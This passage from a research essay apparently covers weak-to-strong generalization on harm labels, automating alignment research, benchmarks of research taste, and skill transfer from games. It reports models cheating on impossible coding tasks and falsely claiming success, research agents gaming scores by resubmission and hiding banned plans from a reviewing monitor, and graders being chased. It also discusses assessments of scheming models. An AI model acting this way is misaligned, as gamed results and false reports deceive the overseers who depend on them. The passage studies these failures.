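Suppose that 100 reviewers judge the cancelled insurance policy and 60 call it harmful. The weak supervisor gives "harmful" a probability of 0.9, the strong student gives it 0.7, and the ceiling model, trained on the reviewers' votes, gives it 0.6. Whether the student has done well depends on the reference label:

| Reference label | Correct answer | Supervisor (0.9) | Student (0.7) | Student pushed to certainty (1.0) |
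|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmful | Right | Right | Right |
| Distribution of votes | 0.6 harmful, 0.4 not | Distance 0.6 | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.8 |
| Policy that counts exposure to risk | Harmful | Right | Right | Right |
| Policy that counts only actual losses | Not harmful | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

When the majority of reviewers decides the label, a student has a PGR of 1 if it matches that label as often as the ceiling model does. It could do this even if 40% of reviewers rejected its answer on every item.

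The second row uses the Manhattan distance, one of the measures that *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes for scoring a model against a distribution of labels. It adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. For the supervisor, that is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. The ceiling model's distance is 0, so full recovery here means reproducing the split among reviewers. The student reduces the distance from 0.6 to 0.2, so the PGR is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.

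This changes which training methods score well. The auxiliary confidence loss pushes a student toward certainty, which raised accuracy on many yes-or-no language tasks. Here it could move the student from 0.7 to 1.0, and its distance would rise to 0.8. The PGR would then be (0.6 − 0.8) / 0.6, or about −0.33, even though the student's answer would still match the majority label. Even with the distribution, somebody has to choose a threshold for whether the agent should cancel the policy.

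With a written policy, full recovery means applying the policy as its writers intended. The two policies in the table give opposite answers, so whether the student is right depends on which policy applies, even if its behavior and the facts stay the same.

Many datasets have only one rater per item, which lowers the highest score a model can average on contested items. If every item split raters 60 to 40 and the answer key used one randomly chosen rater's answer, no model could average above 60%. A supervisor that agreed with the majority on 80% of items would score 56%, only 4 points below a model that always matched the majority. PGR would still be correct on average, as it is with random label errors, but it would measure recovery of the majority's opinion and count the minority's votes as mistakes.

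Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, show how much scoring against an aggregated answer key can overstate a model's performance. They estimated how consistently each rater would answer the same question again, treated the inconsistency as noise, and scored predictions against each rater's stable opinion. On a toxicity task, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to test whether a set of labels is consistent with one shared truth or several valid ones. An experimenter could use this test before deciding what the ceiling model should learn.

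The choice of raters matters too. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a system that lets content moderators choose which kinds of raters a toxicity classifier's decisions should reflect. Their choices changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

### Weak-to-strong experiments on safety and toxicity

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) tested weak-to-strong generalization directly on harm in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*. In the safety task, GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium in recognizing unsafe requests. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.18. Having several supervisors vote on the labels raised the student's score to 0.754, but PGR fell slightly because the supervisors' score rose more.

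Contested values can't explain the low PGR, because the dataset was built from clear cases and no rater had to judge a borderline request. The 6,421 unsafe requests came from two existing collections. Ye and colleagues got the 5,047 safe ones by asking ChatGPT for safe and useful prompts, such as a request to describe the cultural significance of music festivals. Each request's reference label therefore depended on its source, so a model could do well partly by recognizing ChatGPT's style.

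In the toxicity task, GPT-1 and GPT-2 models continued sentences taken from the web, and an automated service called Perspective API scored the results. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. The usual formula gives

PGR = (0.259 − 0.222) / (0.259 − 0.200) ≈ 0.63

The paper's table gives 0.373, which is the share of the gap that the student did not recover.

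Perspective also selected the training text, so this PGR measures how far the student learned to write text that Perspective rates as non-toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people disagreed with Perspective on 49% of the comments in its highest toxicity band, though the sample contained extra disputed comments. A continuation can also count as non-toxic without being good. One such continuation from the student was mostly nonsense about a wife, New York City and a black knight.

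The third task was to judge whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a user's question. The student again did better than its supervisor, but the task tests reading comprehension more than judgment about harm. The results show that weak supervision can improve scores on data about harm, but the study used very small models and labels that leave out the disagreement.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

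*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined whether fairness, robustness and privacy transfer from a weak model to a stronger one. The main experiments used a supervisor with 14 million parameters and a student with 410 million. A property counted as transferred if the student did better on it than the supervisor and the ceiling model did better than the student.

For fairness, the models used data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The reference labels were recorded incomes. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women whom a model predicted to be high earners. To reduce it, they added a penalty to the training loss:

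loss = prediction error + λ × (covariance between sex and prediction)

A larger λ gives more weight to equal treatment and less to accuracy. They used comparable extra training for the other properties and compared three setups:

| Property | No extra training | Extra training for the supervisor only | Extra training for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Did not pass | Did not pass | Passed |
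| Robustness to changes in writing style | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Robustness to adversarial changes | Passed | Did not pass | Passed |
| Privacy | Did not pass | Did not pass | Did not pass |

Training only the supervisor to be fair made the student fairer than before, but not fairer than its supervisor. When both models received extra training, fairness and adversarial robustness improved by up to 3 percentage points, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. The result for adversarial robustness disappeared with a 70-million-parameter supervisor.

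To test privacy, the researchers trained models on Enron emails and measured how much of an email a model could reproduce from its opening. Privacy training reduced this from 18% to 14% for the supervisor, but the student trained on that supervisor's outputs still reproduced 44%. Privacy training for the student itself reduced its figure to 26%. The ceiling model was no more private than the supervisor, since larger models tend to memorize more, so there was no gap between them for the student to close. Better labels can't prevent the leak because it comes from the student memorizing its own training data.

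To measure fairness, the researchers had to choose a definition, and theirs requires equal rates of favorable predictions. Fairness transferred to the student only when they put that definition into the student's training as well. Someone who thinks a fair model is equally accurate for men and women could reject their definition, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. Robustness is closer to chess, because rewriting a film review in Shakespearean English doesn't change whether the reviewer liked the film.

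### When the rules or the cases change

A forced mate that a chess engine found ten years ago is still correctly labeled, but a revised harm policy can make old labels wrong. If the revision reverses 10% of them, a model that applied the old policy perfectly now scores 90%. The test set also has no labels for new kinds of misuse. The DICES conversations have at most five turns, so good results on them would be weak evidence that a model could recognize an agent misusing a company's computers. Even a board game is no longer closed when the player is an agent with tools. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes chess and Go games in which an agent can cheat by calling an engine.

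A fixed test measures accuracy only on the kinds of cases it contains. If a share s of the cases in actual use are new,

accuracy in use = (1 − s) × accuracy on familiar cases + s × accuracy on new cases

If accuracy on a test of familiar cases is 95% and one in five cases in use is new, accuracy in use could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on how many of the new cases are judged correctly. Testing more familiar cases would make the 95% more precise but would hardly narrow this range.

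Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested supervisors that label unfamiliar data. They trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor. With ordinary photographs, the same method had a PGR of about 0.6. On three other image datasets, where the supervisor labelled images from unfamiliar camera locations, hospitals or time periods, PGR averaged 0.02.

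They also ran an experiment close to the problem of harm. They trained a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters on which chat replies people found more helpful, then had it label which replies were more harmless. A student with 7 billion parameters learned from those labels, and GPT-4o judged its replies. PGR was 0.22, compared with 0.23 when the supervisor had learned from harmlessness comparisons. This suggests that supervision can sometimes still work when the supervisor was trained on a different value. But the student had three times as much training data when the supervisor had learned helpfulness, which may have hidden a loss, and the score depends on what GPT-4o rates as harmless.

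RAVEN, the proposed remedy, uses several supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all of them agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. RAVEN raised PGR to 0.59 in the harmlessness experiment and to an average of 0.16 on the three image datasets. In the image experiments, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without seeing correct labels. If supervisors disagreed because they had different values, the same procedure would determine whose values count without anyone deliberately deciding.

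### Predicting what else a trained value will change

Training a model on one value may also change how it applies others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude models should behave. They trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, using either pairs of better and worse replies or examples of good replies.

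They then gave the models 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions, and a language model scored how well each action fitted a given value. If the average score for a value rose from a to a′, they recorded

effect = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

and if it fell, they divided by a instead. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best predictor compared the model's internal activations when it acted for or against each value, and its correlation was 0.45. The limit is about 0.89 for any method that gives each pair of values a single similarity score. These activation patterns were very similar across models, so predictions made with one model may help with another.

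This matters when a harm policy changes. A developer who adds a sentence about empathy can't tell from its wording what else the model will learn. For example, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite a finding that training for empathy can make a model more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Their method could give some warning before training, but most of the variation remains unpredictable.

### How much a written policy settles

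A defender of game experiments could reply that a written policy makes harm nearly clear-cut. Reviewers then have to agree only on whether an action breaks the rules, not on what is good, and the developer can supply the new text when the rules change.

Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple rules, based on whether a text mentions things such as weapons, to labels from people and language models. The rules reproduced 71% to 91% of the labels, depending on the dataset and the labeler, even though the datasets had no detailed guidelines. Much of the labeling evidently follows patterns that a policy could write down. In *Context Reasoner* (2025), training a model to apply privacy and safety laws also improved its results on other legal tests by about 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gains extended to Chinese law. These tests all have answer keys, so they show that skill in applying written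 rules carries over from one set to another.

Clearer instructions would also fix misunderstandings, such as rating the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. A policy could set a common threshold for raters who understand a post the same way but disagree about whether it is hateful or merely offensive.

Judgment is still needed for cases the policy's writers did not foresee and for words that people interpret differently. DICES raters answered detailed questions and still disagreed about whether a chatbot may change the subject or ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. A developer can add a rule for each of these cases, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Their example is a rule that asks for replies that encourage freedom, equality and brotherhood, which nobody can make precise without deciding whose understanding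 of those words should prevail. A policy also can't supply missing facts, such as whether the household lost anything after the agent cancelled its insurance.

Results from games are therefore most relevant to applying a policy in clear cases, which the people who wrote the policy can label reliably. Reliable labels give the strong ceiling a definite meaning. But PGR would measure how well the student applies the policy, not whether the policy identifies harm. For example, if the policy counts only actual losses as harm, a student that recovered the whole gap would let the agent cancel the insurance every time.

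## Research quality: judgments that no program can check

A company can decide what counts as harm under its own policy but not whether a piece of research is right. If an experiment suggests that a new model isn't scheming, no program can check whether that's true, and researchers might not find out for years. One experiment is also rarely enough to show whether the model is safe to release, so somebody has to weigh many results that depend on the same methods and assumptions. In chess, an engine answers each puzzle immediately, and a mistake about one puzzle doesn't affect the next.

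### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues examine a leading proposal for aligning very capable AI, in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on how to align their successors. At each step, people and agents together produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps to assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

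Their argument begins with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning those on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm to see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. Even work that looks crisp involves such judgments. For example, an agent that searches automatically for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

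Agents that learn these tasks from flawed human feedback will repeat the flaws. People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may be too hard for anyone to follow.

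Some evidence suggests that models produce false results when they can't produce true ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that agents make these errors than that careful reviewers will miss them.

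### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might assume that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that its behavior depends on which of them later training selects. Readers who treat the papers as independent would think scheming very unlikely, but if the shared assumption is wrong, it could undermine all ten papers.

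Simple numbers show how much this matters. Suppose researchers start out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper reports a test that the model passed. An innocent model always passes. A scheming model passes half the time if the paper's assumption is right, and always passes if the assumption is wrong. Each paper correctly states a 10% chance that its assumption is wrong. A scheming model's chance of passing one test is then

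0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

If the ten papers make ten unrelated assumptions, its chance of passing every test is 0.55 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.0025. The probability that the model is scheming falls from 50% to 0.0025 / 1.0025, or about 0.25%. If all ten papers share one assumption, its chance of passing every test is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9.2%. That is 36 times as high, although every single paper is exactly as reliable as before.

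| Papers, all favorable | Probability of scheming, unrelated assumptions | Probability of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

Adding ninety more papers that share the assumption hardly reduces the probability. A single eleventh paper with an equally doubtful but unrelated assumption would reduce it from 9.2% to 5.3%. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the mistake comes from combining them as if they were independent.

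In this example, the researchers could at least look for the shared assumption, but Bowkis and colleagues think that many real connections will be unknown. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and human reviewers share biases. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. An agent could make the combining easier by selecting a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its judgment about which papers matter.

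### When trial and error is dangerous

Bowkis and colleagues accept that scientists have often corrected long-standing errors, but they say that self-correction works better in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, than in fields such as psychology. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

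*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, testing a new drug on patients gives the most direct feedback, but a patient may die if the drug fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not hold in people.

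Developers who want an AI system to make money can move along this scale gradually, training it first with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and then on the value of a whole company. Each stage is more direct and carries more financial and legal risk, but developers could usually still learn from a failure. They could not release a misaligned superintelligence and correct it after the catastrophe.

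The note's comparison also shows that a fuzzy task can still have useful feedback. It is hard to say what makes a good document about company culture, but a company can eventually see whether profits rise. A research idea for making models more capable is hard to judge by itself, but researchers can eventually see whether benchmark scores improve. Judgments about alignment may lack this later feedback, at least when they concern models much more capable than any that people have tested safely. Researchers can still safely test many smaller alignment questions, such as whether a lie detector catches a current model's lies.

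### Which proposals researchers prefer

Researchers can also measure whether models judge research as experts do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

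Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterward, researchers from the other pair agreed with 68% of the judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgments, and also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on 77% of them.

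The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, narrowly above chance. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and all their scores were consistent with guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so these results don't show that the newer models are worse than Fable 5. But they also give no sign that models' agreement with these researchers improved along with their other abilities.

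A weak-to-strong experiment on these pairs would be very hard to interpret, because the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling could easily be smaller than the uncertainty in each.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. On those pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

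The comparison with people is somewhat unequal. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models had no discussion. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, so better conditions might help the models. However, no other model improved in both of the formats Baig and colleagues tried.

A more basic problem is that the labels record what ten researchers preferred, not which experiments would have worked. A model would therefore score higher by sharing the researchers' mistakes than by judging correctly where they were wrong. The benchmark also leaves out most of the difficult cases, because it keeps only pairs on which someone had a clear and confident preference.

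Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. In another 23% the researchers disagreed about facts that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would generalize. No experiment would settle the 21% of cases in which they valued importance, practicality and novelty differently. Judging research therefore involves hidden facts, as the honesty problem does, and some of the same contested values as the harm problem.

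Other benchmarks compare AI research ideas with published work, but they disagree about where models are weak. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. It found that models were better at identifying the directions a community works on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it pursues. Experts who didn't know which proposals were AI-written rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political science. The newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading researcher's published work, but their research questions were mostly no better.

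Models do better when a measurable result decides which choice was right. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on experimental taste, and Hall and Myers cite an analysis in which AI systems now exceed an expert baseline at it. So models don't lack research judgment in general. Scores for fuzzier judgments also depend heavily on how the test is set up. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes to the setup produced very different verdicts on an idea's novelty.

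### Mathematics with a proof checker

In the same months, AI systems were solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a program could check. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the proof in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was produced with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step of a proof.

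Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the results of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics research problems with verifiable answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right. The physicists first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. They could settle those disagreements by checking the calculations, but a model and a researcher who disagree about a safety proposal have no calculation that would settle it.

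The contrast shows that a model can reason at the highest level in mathematics and still not predict which safety experiments researchers will value. It is therefore risky to infer skill at judging research from results in domains with exact answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives one observer's impression of a similar split in everyday use. He thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

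A proof checker also makes rare successes useful. If a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of a hundred, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and the checker will identify the valid proof. If the same model had an excellent idea for a safety experiment once in a hundred attempts, somebody would still have to recognize it among the other 99. Some of the difference between the two fields may therefore come from the ability to make many attempts and discard the failures, rather than from how well a model reasons in a single attempt.

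But the contrast doesn't show that the lack of a checker caused the low scores on TASTE. The mathematical results required models to produce proofs, while TASTE requires them to predict preferences. A closer equivalent in mathematics would be predicting which of two open problems mathematicians consider more worth solving, and a proof checker can't help with that either. A list of proved theorems also leaves out the problems models failed to solve, while TASTE counts every pair. Even a perfect judge of research could score well below 100% on TASTE, because other researchers disagree with about a quarter of its labels.

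### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Some parts of alignment research do have scores to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and leaking private information. For up to 48 hours, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly proposed training methods for small open models, tested them and shared the results.

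For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. This scoring discouraged agents from improving on one test while neglecting the others.

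The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements persisted in longer adversarial conversations, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the results did not generalize, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

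Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human methods closed 20%, though Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

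People had already made the hardest judgments to check by choosing the ten failures and the benchmarks that measure them. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The benchmarks are only proxies for how a model will behave after release, and rare or new failures may have no benchmark. The researchers tested for side effects only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

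A benchmark for a fuzzy concept can also reward the wrong change. Training against MASK, for example, might make a model's lies more consistent, since MASK counts a consistent lie as an honest mistake. Tests that the agents never saw reduce this danger only if they don't have the same flaw.

The agents sometimes cheated even though people had defined the goal. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others tried to hide banned plans from the program that reviewed their code. None of the confirmed cases became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

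In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one on problems that people know how to measure.

### How much human review can do

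Jan Leike has long argued that alignment research is easier for people to evaluate than to produce, especially with help from AI. A good reviewer can sometimes find the flaw in a month-long experiment in an afternoon. His view that the truth about fuzzy questions is "out there somewhere" also gives some reason for hope, because supervisors could get closer to it by finding better proxies. But Bowkis and colleagues, citing Leike, report that considerable effort has brought minimal progress on training agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably.

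TASTE gives each side some support. Researchers who judged proposals alone hardly agreed, which is a reason not to rely on individual reviewers. But about a quarter of their disagreements came from misreading a proposal or not knowing earlier work, and an AI assistant could help with both. Finished research should also be easier to judge than a proposal, since the reviewer can examine data and code.

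In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Some of it is "number-go-up" tasks, where success means improving a score. Some is ordinary empirical science, in which researchers interpret experiments and check one another's conclusions. The rest is conceptual work, such as arguments about how future systems might behave, and is the hardest to evaluate. Carlsmith hopes that safely automating the empirical work would also help people automate the conceptual work.

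The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that agents can already do research tasks where the goal is to raise a score. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can delegate such tasks even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can measure the result. This would free human researchers to decide which scores are worth improving and to interpret surprising results. But frmsaul says that some questions are hard to turn into a score, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

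Bowkis and colleagues would reply that reviewing each paper well is not enough if nobody knows how errors in different papers are correlated. AI assistants might not help, because an assistant that shares its weights with the agent that wrote a paper may miss the same mistakes. This is more worrying given evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Existing forms of debate don't solve the problem either, because they break a claim into steps of a deductive argument, while a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a task is still useful when people can judge the parts better than the whole.

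Some conclusions are dangerous to check directly, and that problem is harder to solve with better review. One commenter on the note about unsafe feedback pointed out that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. If that continues, developers could learn from each model before making one that is only slightly more capable. The note lists continuity as an open disagreement, along with how far progress on measurable goals helps with goals that are hard to measure. Chen and colleagues found that their methods kept working on larger models, all of which people could test safely, but the disagreement is mainly about models that are unsafe to test.

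## Whether training on games and puzzles changes behavior elsewhere

Researchers use "generalization" both for a method working in a new domain and for a trained model carrying its skills or habits into one, so the two are easy to confuse. A researcher who finds that bootstrapping works in chess can test whether it also works on judgments of harm by applying it again, with new labels and usually a fresh model. A developer might instead train a model on chess and hope that the same model then reasons better about harm. This second kind of generalization has separate evidence, which is fairly good for skills and much thinner for honesty and values.

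### Chess, puzzles and mathematics

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to play chess. The model first imitated discussions of chess and then games that language models had played against one another, including their reasoning. After that it learned by reinforcement, with Stockfish scoring its moves. The researchers also gave the original model reinforcement learning on mathematics with no chess at all, which makes a useful comparison:

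| Benchmark | What it tests | Original model | After chess | After mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles about who lives in which house | 25.9 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 18.6 | 19.3 | 21.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench | Programming | 41.3 | 39.8 | 42.4 |
| CruxEval | Working out what code does | 73.3 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
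| DROP | Reading comprehension | 85.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 |

The gain on ZebraLogic is large, and it came mostly from small and medium-sized puzzles. Elsewhere chess training did little or slight harm, and mathematics training did at least as well on all five of the other benchmarks. (The paper's discussion lists LiveCodeBench among the improvements, but the final chess model scored the same as the original. Only some of the other training mixtures improved on it.)

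It isn't clear how much of the ZebraLogic gain is due to chess. Imitating chess play alone raised the score to 30.4, and adding reinforcement learning on mathematics raised it to 42.4, so most of the gain did not need reinforcement learning on chess. The model may have picked up a way of working from the games it imitated, many of which probably came from stronger models. In the examples that Liu, He and colleagues give, the model takes more steps than before and sometimes checks its answer against every clue.

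In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate correct solutions to four kinds of constraint puzzle. They then used reinforcement learning on the puzzles, with a program checking the finished boards. The added training included no mathematics. They tested the model on 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. The share solved rose from 16% to 23% after imitation and to 29% after reinforcement learning.

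The chance that a single attempt was right rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. On the easier AIME problems it rose from 9.4% to 29.6%, and nearly all of that gain came from the imitation stage. As with machine-checked proofs, a gain that appears only over 32 attempts is much more useful when a program can pick out the attempt that succeeded.

Reinforcement learning on the puzzles also weakened some habits that are useful on hard mathematics, where the first approach often fails. The model tried out a tentative idea 0.6 times per mathematics solution on average, down from 2.0, and it backtracked about a fifth as often as before. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model had become good at choosing the right approach to a puzzle, so abandoning an approach seldom earned a reward.

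They then gave extra reward for correct puzzle solutions that the model would have been unlikely to produce before reinforcement learning. Some of the lost habits returned, and the share of olympiad problems solved rose to 36%. These results at most suggest that the two changes are linked, since the recovered habits appeared in only 3 of the 24 successful attempts on problems that only this version could solve. Still, the drop in backtracking shows that practice on puzzles can teach a habit that helps more on the puzzles than elsewhere.

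*SPIRAL* (2025) had models play zero-sum games against themselves and found improvements on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Some ways of reasoning transferred better than others. Case-by-case analysis was about as common in mathematics solutions (71%) as in the games (72%). Expected-value calculations fell from 78% in the games to 28% in mathematics, unsurprisingly, because few mathematics problems require them.

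These three studies are good evidence that what models learn from games carries over to other tasks. But every benchmark they used outside games and puzzles has an answer key, and none of the studies evaluated essays, advice or research plans. The results therefore show transfer only between tasks with clear criteria for success.

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Training on checkable problems can also make a model less likely to answer "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. A model with a 5% chance of being right then averages 0.05 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

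Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then asked the models questions with no answer, including mathematics problems with a missing fact and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On one set of unanswerable mathematics problems, a Qwen model gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterward. All four models gave it less often after training, on both factual and mathematical questions.

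In one example, the original problem described a list of consecutive positive integers starting with 1, from which one number was erased. It gave the average of the rest and asked for the erased number. The researchers deleted the condition that the list started with 1, which left infinitely many possibilities. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) found the same tendency more widely. Training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at declining to answer. It also tested the training stages of one model family separately and found that the stage with checkable rewards reduced abstention. However, more accurate models abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information and worse on questions about events after their training data ended.

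A small change to the training can reverse the effect. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. One Qwen model then refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% after ordinary training, even though all of its training problems were mathematical. A Llama model refused 70%, compared with 1% after ordinary training. A smaller model specialized in mathematics improved much less. Accuracy on answerable mathematics mostly fell by 5 points or less, though it fell by up to 10 on a test of only 40 problems.

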